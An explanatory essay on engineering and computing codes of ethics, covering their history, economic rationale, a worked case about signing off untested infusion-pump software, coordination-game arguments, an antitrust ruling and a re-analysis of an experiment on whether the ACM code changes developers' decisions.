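# Professional ethics boards and engineering codes: how they work and whether they sustain public trust in technology

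## How professional codes and ethics boards are supposed to earn trust

A profession is an occupation whose members share specialist training and accept common standards of conduct, which a body of their own often enforces. Medicine and law are the usual models. Engineers organised along similar lines in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and computing practitioners began to follow in the 1960s. The professional bodies that represent or regulate them use a few main tools. A code of ethics sets out in writing what members owe the public, their employers, their clients and one another. Some bodies also run an ethics board, which publishes non-binding advisory opinions on what the code requires in a described case. In a disciplinary process, a body investigates a member and can reprimand, suspend or expel them. A licence goes further because it is legal permission to practise, which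 the state or a body it empowers can withdraw. AI companies have copied some of these tools, mainly the written principles and the boards.

People who defend professional codes and ethics boards usually claim that practitioners behave better under them and that the public can therefore rely on those practitioners. Either claim could be true without the other.

### The information gap

A driver cannot check the load calculations for a bridge, and an online shopper cannot inspect the program that will store their card number. Both rely on people whose work they cannot judge.

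The economist Kenneth Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, examined the effects of this kind of gap in knowledge between doctors and patients. Patients cannot try a treatment before having it, and both sides know that the doctor understands its likely effects far better. Arrow pointed out that the gap would do little harm if patients could insure themselves against a treatment failing, since they would then in effect pay by results, but nobody sells that insurance. Patients therefore want some assurance that doctors are using their knowledge to best advantage. Because they cannot watch and judge the work themselves, they rely on a general belief in the doctor's ability. The obligation to give the best care becomes part of what the doctor sells, though patients cannot fully inspect that part either.

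Arrow thought this explained two customs in medicine. Doctors hardly advertised or competed openly on price, because they didn't want to look like people out to maximise their income. And society required doctors to be licensed, which restricted entry to the profession, to reduce patients' uncertainty about quality. He called medicine an extreme case but said all professions share some of its properties.

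George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars to show how badly a market can go wrong when buyers cannot tell good from bad. Suppose the quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers see only the price. If the price is 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. A buyer values that at 0.75 and won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of the better remaining cars won't sell either, and the average falls again. At any price *p* up to 2, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth ¾*p* to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

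Akerlof's argument about the used-car market also applies to engineers. An engineer who spends an extra week checking a design cannot charge for that week if clients cannot see the difference. Akerlof argued that in such markets the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the seller who supplied it. He listed licensing, along with guarantees and brand names, among the institutions that counteract this problem.

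Engineering differs from both examples in who bears the risk. Arrow's patient both pays the doctor and bears the risk. The client for a bridge is a railway or a government, which may employ its own engineers, while the people at risk never hired anyone and cannot choose another engineer. An engineer can therefore serve the client faithfully without narrowing the public's gap in knowledge.

Neither paper proves that codes or licences work. Arrow printed in a footnote the economist Reuben Kessel's objection that licensing guarantees a doctor's training but not continued good performance as medicine changes. Akerlof warned that institutions that arise to close the information gap can concentrate power, with harmful consequences. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled markets in which buyers lack information about quality and found that a minimum standard may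 or may not make society better off. By that result, the lemons problem alone cannot justify licensing. The information gap explains why people want such institutions, but the merits of any particular one remain an empirical question.

### Two routes and three effects

Codes and boards could produce trust in two ways. They could improve how practitioners behave, and better conduct could lead to better products that people come to trust through experience. Or people could begin to trust as soon as they see a code, licence or board, before anyone knows whether the products are any better.

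Arrow noted that, over the long run, buyers can check whether their trust in a seller makes sense against their experience of the seller's quality. He also wrote about the value of "clear and prominent signals", which work immediately. Experience teaches well only when people get enough trials, and he observed that patients with a severe illness generally do not. Experience also teaches drivers little about bridges, because a badly designed bridge feels the same to drive over as a good one until it falls. Experience should therefore work tolerably well for a phone app that crashes every week and poorly for a dam, so professions that handle rare, severe failures have to rely on signals.

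The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is computing's main professional body. Writing about its code, Anderson, Johnson and colleagues described a code combined with an ethics review board as the way for a profession to show the public that it deserved to regulate itself. The board was also meant to deter misconduct.

It helps to separate three things that a code, licence or board might do.

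- A **conduct effect** is a change in what practitioners do. To show one, researchers need to compare behaviour with and without the code: how often engineers disclose a conflict of interest, say, or refuse to sign off a design. Giving the code to a randomly chosen half of a group makes the cleanest test. Practitioners' own reports that the code matters to them are much weaker evidence.
- A **product effect** is a change in the safety or quality of what people build. The evidence would be counts of collapses, defects or injuries in comparable places or periods, with some way of ruling out other causes such as better steel or a new building law.
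- A **trust effect** is a change in how far the public relies on the profession or its products. Here the evidence would be that people choose, use or pay for something more readily once they know about the licence or board. Surveys of attitudes can help, but a person may tell a pollster one thing and do another.

An experiment that shows people a seal of approval and asks how they feel about a product tests only the short route, in which the seal itself affects trust. It does not measure engineers' conduct or the quality of their products. A study of defect rates measures product quality but not whether the public trusts the products.

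### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust here means the public's willingness to rely on someone or something, whether or not it is deserved. Trustworthiness means actually being competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that public debate dwells on trust and neglects trustworthiness. Trust is valuable to the people who place it only if they place it well. Her examples include both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. Investors gave billions to Bernard Madoff, who ran a fraud, and parents refused the measles vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than the disease. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." The proper aim is to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest.

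Public trust in a profession can change independently of how well its members work, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two associations of house inspectors, and in both, members miss a serious fault in 4 houses out of 100. The first association publishes a code and gives members a seal for their websites, but never investigates a complaint. Its members still miss faults in 4 houses out of 100, but buyers like the seal and hire them more readily. The second association makes its members check one another's reports and tells nobody outside. Missed faults fall to 2 in 100, but trust stays the same, because a buyer who hires one inspector in ten years can't notice that the chance of a sound inspection has risen from 96 to 98 per cent.

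O'Neill gave a reason to expect some professional seals to be poor evidence of trustworthiness. Untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, because a visibly false claim fails at once, so they will want the same credentials as trustworthy people. A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if a careless practitioner would find it harder to get than a careful one.

O'Neill counted professional codes among what she called systems of accountability, which she said should both create incentives for good performance and give outsiders evidence for deciding whom to trust. A system can fail at either. Hospital consent forms, for instance, protect doctors from liability, but many patients cannot understand what they are signing. She also claimed that public trust in the people held to account had fallen during two or three decades of tighter accountability. Scandals could have caused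 both the new rules and the distrust, so this correlation does little to show that accountability backfires, but it does count against the assumption that more accountability must raise trust. Polls cannot settle the matter by themselves either, because someone who trusts a profession in general may still sensibly distrust a particular member of it. In a 2007 poll O'Neill cited, 90 per cent of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18 per cent said the same of journalists.

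### How engineers came to write codes

Engineers at first thought a written code of ethics insulting. The physician Thomas Percival had proposed one for medicine in 1803, and the American Medical Association adopted a version of it in 1847. In 1877 the secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) offered its board a short resolution saying that an engineer should leave a job if his employer overruled him on matters of serious risk to life. According to Hoke (2007), the society's general counsel, the directors thought no respectable engineer needed to be told this, and resolved instead that it was "inexpedient for this Society to instruct its members" on such duties. In their view, trust rested on engineers' personal honour.

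On 29 August 1907 the Quebec Bridge collapsed while under construction over the St Lawrence, killing about 75 men. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908), written by three engineers, traced the collapse to defective design of the lower chords, the main compression members along the bottom of the truss. Peter Szlapka of the Phoenix Bridge Company had designed them, and Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had approved them. The two men had also underestimated the bridge's own weight and never corrected the figure. The commissioners ruled out neglect, ignorance of common professional knowledge and cost-cutting as causes. They thought the problem was beyond the two engineers' ability.

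The commissioners also found that the "complete confidence" officials had placed in Cooper "was deserved", given his record. Everything known beforehand suggested he could be trusted, but he lacked the competence this bridge demanded. In testimony quoted by Griggs (2016) in *Quebec Bridge, part 2*, Cooper said he had accepted the work partly on faith in Szlapka's "ability and probity" when he could not study it properly himself. The commissioners blamed the bridge company as well as individuals, criticising it for appointing a chief engineer with too little bridge experience, which left supervision loose.

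The trade press saw at once that the disaster hurt other engineers too. *Engineering News* called public confidence "an asset of the whole engineering profession", which is close to the point Akerlof made about the group sixty years later. *Engineering Record* took the opposite position after the inquiry, insisting that the failure in no way reflected on American engineers as a profession.

American engineers did write codes soon afterwards. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers, a predecessor of IEEE, adopted one in 1912, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, and ASCE's members approved theirs in September 1914. According to Hoke, ASCE's members had come to think that civil engineering needed a code to keep its status beside medicine and law. The ASCE code's six clauses dealt with clients and fellow engineers, not the public.

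In Canada, the mining engineer and professor Herbert Haultain proposed a ceremony in 1922 in which new graduates would commit themselves to high ethical standards, and Rudyard Kipling wrote the text. Six engineers took the obligation at the first ceremony, in Montreal on 25 April 1925, and each received an iron ring to wear on the little finger of the working hand. The Corporation of the Seven Wardens, which runs the ceremony, traces it to the Quebec Bridge collapse in *A Brief History of the Calling of An Engineer* and counts more than half a million engineers who have taken the obligation since. *Dean Wells pays tribute to the iron ring's legacy* (Wells and Kresta, 2025) likewise describes the ceremony as a response to "failure and broken trust". However, Haultain proposed it fifteen years after the collapse, and according to the Corporation's history, he complained in 1922 that engineers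 lacked a unifying spirit, so fellowship was at least part of the motive. The popular story that the first rings were made from the bridge's wreckage is false, as The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Iron Ring* explains.

Engineering codes made public safety the top duty only later. In 1946 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) approved canons drafted by a joint committee of engineering societies, and in 1964 it replaced them with its own code. ASCE's board put the duty to hold public safety "paramount" into its code only in September 1976, 99 years after the rejected resolution. Hoke (2011) calls that revision a sweeping change in philosophy. Hoke (2014) discusses the case of an engineer who finds that a client is disposing of waste illegally, expects the client to do nothing, and keeps quiet because she signed a confidentiality agreement. Hoke judges that the engineer's silence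 might have been acceptable under the 1914 code but would breach the modern one.

As engineering codes gave safety higher priority, they also lost the clauses that protected engineers from one another, and much of the pressure to remove them came from the government. To comply with a Justice Department antitrust decree, ASCE dropped its bans on underbidding and on supplanting a colleague in the 1970s. It dropped its restriction on advertising in the 1990s. NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers* records a similar order from the Federal Trade Commission in 1993, after which the society also revoked two of its ethics board's past opinions. Arrow had read these same practices as signals of good faith, and he thought uncertainty explained the professions' rules better than any wish to raise incomes. American regulators concluded that such rules suppressed competition in engineering.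 Arrow and the regulators could both be right, since a ban on price-cutting may reassure clients and also overcharge them.

Computing adopted professional codes after most of these arguments had started. ACM issued guidelines for professional conduct in 1966 and a full code in 1972, which it replaced in 1992 and again in 2018.

### Who the main bodies are

Most of the organisations that write the well-known codes have no legal power over who may work.

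| Body | Who belongs | Power over the right to practise |
|---|---|---|
| ASCE | Civil engineers, mainly American | None; membership is voluntary |
| IEEE | Electrical and electronics engineers, and many computing specialists | None; membership is voluntary |
| NSPE | Professional engineers in the United States, across all fields | None; membership is voluntary |
| ACM | Computing researchers and practitioners | None; membership is voluntary |
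| BCS | Computing practitioners, mainly British | None; membership is voluntary |
| US state licensing boards | Engineers who hold the state's licence | Can grant, refuse or withdraw the licence |
| Canadian provincial and territorial bodies, such as Quebec's order of engineers | Engineers registered in that province or territory | Can grant, refuse or withdraw registration |

American states adopted engineering licence laws one at a time, from Wyoming in 1907 to Montana in 1947, according to course material from the training company Decatur Professional Development (2025). In Canada, people can mistake the iron ring for a sign of registration. The Alberta camp of the Corporation of the Seven Wardens tells the public that it is not one, and that only the provincial and territorial bodies register engineers. Voluntary societies can still investigate and expel members, but an American engineer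 expelled by ASCE may keep signing drawings unless the state board acts against the licence.

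## What the codes say and how a practitioner uses them

The voluntary societies cannot stop anyone from practising, so their codes work mainly by giving practitioners wording they can follow or quote to a manager. Engineers and programmers have four main codes. NSPE's is for professional engineers in every field. IEEE's is a short pledge that its members make. ACM's 2018 code is for all computing professionals and gives a paragraph or more of guidance under each principle. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society jointly approved the fourth, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, in 1999. It is the most detailed on software, with eight principles and 80 numbered clauses.

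All four texts are older than today's AI systems. NSPE last revised its code in July 2019 and was still publishing that version in June 2026. The IEEE Computer Society was still posting the 1999 ACM/IEEE-CS software code in 2026. Two of the codes mention AI briefly. ACM's principle 2.5 calls for "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning systems, and IEEE members agree to help society understand "intelligent systems". The NSPE and ACM/IEEE-CS codes do not mention AI.

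### Comparing the clauses

| | NSPE | IEEE | ACM | ACM/IEEE-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Hold public safety, health and welfare "paramount" | Same wording, plus privacy and sustainable development | Treat the public good as the paramount consideration; avoid harm | Act consistently with the public interest |
| Employer | Act as "faithful agents or trustees" | No separate duty | Follow workplace rules unless there is a compelling ethical reason not to; keep confidences | Serve employer and client, so far as the public interest allows |
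| Competence | Take only work that education or experience qualifies you for | Same, or disclose your limits fully first | Disclose missing expertise; the employer may allow time to learn | Be qualified for each project; be open about limits |
| Honesty | Put all relevant information in reports | Make honest, realistic claims from the available data | Disclose a system's capabilities, limits and potential problems | Give realistic estimates and state their uncertainty |
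| Reporting | If overruled where life or property is in danger, notify employer or client and any other appropriate authority | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public | Report signs of risk; whistle-blowing "may be necessary" if leaders do not act | Disclose actual or potential danger to appropriate people or authorities |
| Enforcement | Report alleged violations to professional bodies and, when relevant, public authorities | Support colleagues in following the code; do not retaliate against people who report | Consider reporting breaches to ACM, which may take remedial action | Violations are inconsistent with being a software engineer; no penalty attached |

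The codes differ most on loyalty to the employer. NSPE makes it one of six fundamental canons, alongside public safety. IEEE's 1979 code also included a duty to employers, limited by the rest of the code, but the current pledge has no such clause. The codes also vary in how firmly they bind. NSPE's code states engineers' duties with "shall", while ACM's uses "should" for computing professionals. In the ACM/IEEE-CS code, the words "shall, as appropriate" introduce nearly every list of clauses, which gives a reluctant engineer some room to decide that a clause doesn't apply.

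*Codes of conduct*, a chapter from an engineering ethics course at Delft, distinguishes three kinds of code. Aspirational codes announce values to outsiders, advisory codes help members judge particular cases, and disciplinary codes are meant to make everyone comply. The chapter classes most engineers' professional codes as advisory. In *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) wrote that the codes are worded like statutes but are "more like guides to conscience", and that an engineer who broke one was unlikely to face even formal censure.

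### A worked case: sixty tests left to run

Suppose a company makes control software for hospital infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. The engineer responsible for the release has run 340 of the 400 planned tests, and the software passed all 340. The other 60 check what the pump does if the power fails during a dose, and they will take two more weeks. A hospital expects delivery on Friday, and the engineer's manager tells her to sign the release form.

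Under clause 1.03 of the ACM/IEEE-CS code, she can approve software only if she has a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests. Nobody knows how the pump behaves in a power failure, so she cannot have that belief and must refuse to sign. Clause 5.11 also bars software engineering managers from asking her to do anything inconsistent with the code.

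Under the NSPE code, whether she can sign depends on whether a regulation or technical standard requires the 60 tests, because Rule II.1.b lets engineers approve only documents that conform to "applicable standards". If one does, she cannot sign. If her employer insists, III.2.b requires her to notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. This assumes that a release form counts as a plan or specification, though NSPE seems to have had drawings in mind. If no standard covers power failure in this kind of pump, these rules give her no grounds to refuse. She still cannot sign a form stating that testing is complete, because II.3.a requires truthful reports with all relevant information. But she might sign one that lists the 60 missing tests, unless she judges that shipping the pump would put patients at risk.

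Luegenbiehl and Davis found the same gap when they applied the codes of the time to the Challenger disaster. On the night of 27 January 1986, Robert Lund was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. His engineers unanimously advised against launching the next morning, and he agreed. Seals in the boosters, called O-rings, had eroded on earlier flights, worst on the coldest, and the company had done almost no testing below 40°F (about 4°C). The forecast was close to freezing. After NASA objected to the evidence, Lund's boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind, and the shuttle exploded during lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. NSPE's rule about accepted standards would not have helped him, because this use of O-rings was too new to have a standard.

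After refusing, the pump engineer has to decide whom to tell. Under both codes, she raises the problem with her employer. Going further under NSPE's II.1.a depends on someone overruling her "under circumstances that endanger life or property". She doesn't know that the pump is dangerous, only that nobody has checked. Her manager can argue that 340 passes and no failures show no danger, much as NASA complained that Thiokol's evidence was thin. That argument would be weaker under clause 1.04 of the ACM/IEEE-CS code, which extends to "potential danger" that she reasonably believes to be associated with the software. In effect, the ACM/IEEE-CS wording puts the burden of proof on the people who want to ship, while NSPE's wording can be read as putting it on her.

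NSPE's clauses conflict, at least on their face, over whether she may tell the hospital. II.1.a requires her to notify the "employer or client", and the hospital is the company's client. But III.4 forbids her to disclose confidential information about an employer's technical processes without consent, and it has no exception for safety. She can resolve the conflict by combining clauses. II.1.c allows disclosures that the code itself requires, II.1.a requires this one if life is in danger, and a "paramount" duty to the public should outrank III.4. That reading seems right, but she has to work it out herself while the company's lawyer cites III.4 against her. The ACM/IEEE-CS code avoids the problem because clause 2.05 protects confidences only where secrecy is consistent with the public interest and the law.

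The ACM/IEEE-CS code also has a gap in its sequence of steps. Under 6.12 she should raise a significant violation with the people involved, and under 6.13 she should go to the authorities when it is clear that talking to them is impossible, counter-productive or dangerous. Suppose her manager listens politely and ships the pump anyway. Clause 6.13 doesn't cover this case, because talking was only ineffective. She would have to fall back on 1.04, which leaves her to decide which authority is "appropriate". A medical device has a regulator, but a program that schedules warehouse shifts may not.

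The manager might cite ACM's 2018 code as permission to ship the pumps now and monitor them in use. Under Principle 2.5, practitioners must frequently reassess a system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict, "or it should not be deployed". But the principle fits systems whose behaviour no finite set of tests can determine, as with much machine learning, and is a poor excuse for skipping tests that would take two weeks.

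The codes are also vague about who the public is. The pump's patients plainly qualify, but the astronauts are a harder case because they worked for Thiokol's client. Luegenbiehl and Davis concluded that "public" must pick people out by some relevant feature. It can't mean everyone at once, since few dangers threaten everybody equally, and if it meant anyone at all, no one could build an aeroplane or a mountain tunnel. Davis proposed vulnerability as the relevant feature, so that the public includes people who lack the information, technical knowledge or time to protect themselves from what the engineer does. By that test, astronauts who knew nothing of the O-ring data are part of the public.

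### Why refuse, if someone else will sign?

If the engineer refuses to sign, her manager can hand the form to a colleague. If the colleague signs, the pump ships on Friday anyway and the engineer has damaged her career for nothing. In *Thinking Like an Engineer*, the philosopher Michael Davis (1991) used Lund's case to examine this problem. He described a code as a convention between professionals who want to serve the same ideal, which for engineers is roughly to make safe and useful objects efficiently. The code protects each of them from pressure to cut corners by making it reasonably likely that the others will not take advantage of their good conduct.

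Luegenbiehl and Davis argued that without such a convention, an engineer could object only on personal grounds, and an employer might fairly treat her qualms as a disability, like a tendency to make errors. The convention lets her object as an engineer and gives her manager reason to expect the same answer from the next engineer he asks.

A small game shows how this could work. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists the pump engineer's payoff first and her colleague's second.

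| | Colleague refuses | Colleague signs |
|---|---|---|
| **She refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **She signs** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both refuse, the company runs the tests and both keep their jobs and self-respect (3 points each). If only one signs, that person gets the credit (4) and the other loses out (0). If both sign, the pump ships untested and they share the worry and the blame (1 each). Whatever her colleague does, she gains a point by signing, and the same is true for him. So both sign and get 1 each instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off.

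Agreeing to a code does not change these payoffs. After both engineers have promised to refuse, one who signs while the other refuses still gets 4 points instead of 3. Breaking the convention has to carry some penalty, and Luegenbiehl and Davis listed several informal ones, including a bad conscience, colleagues who will no longer work with you, and a government that bars you from projects it funds. Suppose these penalties take 2 points from someone who signs while the other refuses, and nothing if both sign, because few people resent the breach of a rule that nobody keeps. The lone signer's payoff then falls from 4 to 2. Each engineer now does best to refuse if she expects her colleague to refuse (3 against 2), and to sign if she expects him to sign (1 against 0). Davis called a code "a solution to a coordination problem", and this revised game is one. The code is meant to make each engineer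 confident that the other will refuse.

The revised game also accounts for a concession in the 1992 text. Luegenbiehl and Davis wrote that if engineers did not generally act as their code requires, the code would be a "dead letter" and Lund would have no professional reason to follow it.

The outcome changes if the manager can go outside the convention, to a contractor or a product manager who has never heard of the code and loses nothing by signing. If both engineers refuse, the outsider signs, the pump ships, and the engineers get 0 each instead of 3. An engineer who signs gets 2 if her colleague refuses and 1 if he signs, while refusing gets her 0 either way, so both sign again. If the manager has only some chance *q* of finding an outsider, an engineer who refuses alongside her colleague gets 3 × (1 − *q*) on average, while signing when he refuses gets her 2. Refusing is better only while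 *q* is below one third. Other numbers would move the threshold, but a convention among engineers can always fail this way if replacements are easy enough to find.

Lichtenberg's *What Are Codes of Ethics For?* (1996) gives a similar account of how codes change incentives. When many people follow a rule, each gives up less by following it, and each person's compliance does more good. Lichtenberg thought that compliance above some threshold would probably be enough in most cases. That is plausible for her example of restrictions on advertising, where one advertiser who breaks the rule does limited harm. But a release form needs only one signature, so one willing signer can undo everyone else's refusal.

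Davis anticipated a version of this objection. In his retelling, Lund's boss warns that if Thiokol blocks the launch, NASA will look for "someone more agreeable to supply boosters". Davis gives a moral answer. He argues that Lund could defend signing only by appealing to his own interests and his company's, and that Lund could not accept that defence from other engineers, because a code with that exception would fail in the cases it exists for. This gives Lund a good reason not to sign, but it doesn't show that refusing would have saved the astronauts if another supplier or signatory had been available. A code can therefore change engineers' conduct, by leading them to refuse, without changing the product.

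The convention's effect therefore depends heavily on whom it covers. Davis distinguishes codes like NSPE's, which apply to all engineers, from those like IEEE's, which apply only to the society's members. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society address their joint code to anyone "claiming to be or aspiring to be a software engineer", so a company can give the form to someone who makes no such claim. A law that reserved the signature for licensed people would reduce the number of outsiders who could sign, but Luegenbiehl and Davis observed that most American engineers had no licence.

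### Can a society legislate ethics?

John Ladd, another philosopher, thought the idea of a code of ethics was confused. In *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics* (1980) he argued that ethics consists of deliberation and argument among people who think for themselves. *Objections to and Mischievous Side Effects of Codes of Ethics* (2015), a teaching summary of his essay, lists among his objections that codes "confuse ethics with law-making". On Ladd's view, a professional society can make rules for its members and punish them, but it cannot settle by vote what is right. He also worried that codes draw attention to small questions about individual conduct and away from large ones about what the profession does to society. The pump case partly supports this worry. The clauses cover one engineer's signature in detail, but none helps much with the question of why a company promised a delivery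 date before it had planned enough time for testing.

Lichtenberg replied that if the trouble lies in the word "ethics", we can say "code of conduct" instead and lose nothing. We punish murder without worrying about the murderer's autonomy, because sometimes what people do matters more than why they do it. On her account, a code creates a presumption in favor of obeying it, which a member who disagrees can override, preferably in public if the matter is serious. She added that people often do wrong because they have never described to themselves what they are doing, which Ladd's picture of the deliberating individual leaves out. An explicit clause makes that description harder to avoid. An engineer who thinks of the form as routine paperwork may stop when she reads that signing it means vouching for the pump's safety.

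Heinz Luegenbiehl, Davis's co-author on the 1992 text, had taken a position between the two in 1983. He proposed that engineering societies replace their codes with guides that would help engineers reason through a case but leave the decision to them. The societies have adopted much of this. ACM describes its code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and the preamble to the ACM/IEEE-CS code has a similar warning. Luegenbiehl later put less weight on the engineer's independence. In *Ethical Autonomy and Engineering* (2004), he considered whether engineering ethics might do without professional autonomy as a requirement, though he thought that stressing it could still be the best approach in some societies.

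Davis's argument brings out a drawback of guides. The pump engineer can tell her manager that clause 1.03 forbids her to sign, and he can predict that the next software engineer will read it the same way. If she has only a list of considerations to weigh, he can ask her to weigh them again. Firm rules suit the few decisions where engineers need to rely on one another's refusals. Which authority to tell, and when, varies so much from case to case that guidance is probably the most a professional society can offer.

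### When the convention protects the members

Critics also object that professions write codes for their own benefit. The Delft chapter reports that some scholars see codes mainly as a way to gain status and privileges. The best evidence for this view is the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Section 11(c) of NSPE's code then prohibited members from submitting competitive bids, and the Justice Department sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. NSPE defended the ban as a safety measure, arguing that engineers who competed on price would skimp on design work, leaving the public with dangerous structures.

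The Court ruled against the society. Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion held that the Sherman Act rests on a judgment that competition serves buyers, in quality and safety as well as price, so a profession cannot defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The ruling therefore did not depend on whether NSPE was right that low bids made bridges less safe.

NSPE's defence has the same structure as Davis's. If we replace "signs" with "undercuts on price" in the table, the ban on bidding becomes the convention that saves everyone from a race to the bottom. Davis wrote that a code protects members from "certain consequences of competition", and Lichtenberg's advertising example is close to the kind of rule that American regulators made the engineering societies drop. The convention argument is therefore not enough by itself to distinguish a good code from a cartel. It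 helps to ask who bears the burden and who benefits. Engineers who refuse to approve an untested pump bear the burden themselves for the benefit of strangers, whereas an agreement not to bid makes clients pay more whether or not anyone is safer.

Defenders reply that the codes no longer contain such rules, which is true of bidding. NSPE still prints a notice under its code that a federal court rescinded section 11(c) and that nothing in the code prohibits price quotations or competitive bids "at any time or in any amount". But it took a court order to remove the ban, so its absence is weak evidence that the profession changed its mind. In a statement below the notice, NSPE's executive committee says that engineers may still individually refuse to bid, state societies may still lobby for laws under which public agencies choose engineers without price competition, and state boards may keep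 their own bans. In *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, a legal brief for fellow practitioners, Quinn (1980) also pointed out that the ruling did not require anyone to bid.

Some protective clauses remain. Under III.7.a of NSPE's code, an engineer in private practice may not review another engineer's work for the same client unless the other engineer knows about it or has left the job. The rule gives the original designer a chance to explain choices that a reviewer might misread. It also prevents a client who doubts a design from getting a second opinion without the designer's knowledge while the designer is still on the job.

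## Whether codes and oaths change what people do

Davis's convention protects the public only if engineers act on it. Researchers have tested whether codes and oaths change what people do by showing some people a code, or asking them to take an oath, and comparing their choices with other people's. They have also compared companies that adopted a code with companies that didn't. Most participants were students, office workers or people paid to take part online. The most direct evidence about engineers' codes comes from one small experiment with software developers.

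### The ACM code experiment

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short descriptions of dilemmas at work and asked what they would do. The students came from a third-year software engineering course and earned extra credit for taking part. The professionals had at least five years' experience, and most were over 40.

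The researchers based most of the vignettes on questions programmers posted to an online forum, and adapted others from an older study of business students. They tested 21 vignettes on nine graduate students and kept 11, favouring those the graduate students disagreed on, since people don't need a code to answer an easy question. Each vignette offered two possible actions and an "unsure" option. In one, a developer with work to finish could either copy company data to a personal hard drive and continue at home, or stay late at the office.

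Participants read that they had just joined an invented company as lead developer. The researchers randomly told one group that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture, and the other that the backbone was the ACM code. The second group also received a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Because the groups were random, any large difference between their answers would probably be due to the code.

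For each vignette, McNamara and colleagues ran a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everyone's answers together and checks whether the two groups' ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Running eleven tests makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows. If only one vignette stands out, it counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/11, or about 0.0045.

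No vignette met that standard, among students or professionals. Two students neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the page describing the company, and excluding them did not change the result.

The university announced the result under the headline *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, which claims more than the data can support. NSPE told American engineers in *Can a Code of Ethics Influence Ethical Decision Making In Software Engineering?* (2019) that simply having a code isn't enough. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) also cited the result in its discussion of whether ethical guidelines change individual decisions at all.

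### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

The paper prints the number of people who chose each answer, which is enough to work out how precise the result is. On a vignette about the responsibility to report, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose option A (71%), against 33 of the 56 who did not (59%). The gap is 12.5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would vary by luck from one sample to the next, is

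√(0.71 × 0.29 / 49 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 56) ≈ 0.092, or 9.2 points.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, runs from about −6 to +31 points. The data are therefore compatible with a code that does nothing and with one that changes the answer of nearly a third of developers. The table gives the same calculation for four of the professionals' vignettes.

| Vignette | Chose A with the code | Chose A without it | Gap in points (95% interval) |
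|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility to report | 35 of 49 (71%) | 33 of 56 (59%) | +13 (−6 to +31) |
| Intellectual property | 35 of 49 (71%) | 28 of 56 (50%) | +21 (+3 to +40) |
| Test-evading software | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) | +5 (−13 to +24) |
| User data collection | 15 of 49 (31%) | 22 of 56 (39%) | −9 (−27 to +9) |

If the code did move answers on reporting by 12.5 points, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about one time in four, even without the correction for multiple tests. The researchers would have needed around 225 professionals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect of 12.5 points would matter in practice. If option A meant reporting the problem, which isn't clear from the paper, one more engineer in every eight would report it.

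The intellectual property vignette shows why the correction is needed. Taken alone, its 21-point gap would be statistically significant, with a p-value of roughly 0.025. But even if the code had no effect, eleven independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about a quarter of the time. The students showed no sign of an effect. Of those shown the code, 13 of 29 chose A, compared with 16 of 34 without it. The gap is probably luck, although the experiment was too small to be sure.

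The one difference McNamara and colleagues found did not come from the code. After the vignettes, they asked participants whether any of the situations reminded them of a news story. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that recognised an official test. None of them had agreed to write test-evading software, while students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to do so (p = .013).

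On that vignette, 12 students chose option A and 47 chose B. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal chose to cheat, so those who did must be among the other 44. Option B had too many takers to be the cheating option, which means that 12 of the 44 (27%) chose to cheat. The researchers suggested that developers might decide better if they could connect their choices with well-known scandals. That is a reasonable idea to test, but students were not randomly assigned to know the story. Those who followed the news may have differed in other ways, and a student who had just agreed to write the software may not have wanted to bring up Volkswagen.

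Assuming the professionals saw the options in the same order, 42 of the 105 said they would write the software, a larger share than among the students. Twenty-one of those 42 had just been told that their company's culture rested on the ACM code.

### What one reading can test

The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Such an appeal may already have some of the same effect as a code.

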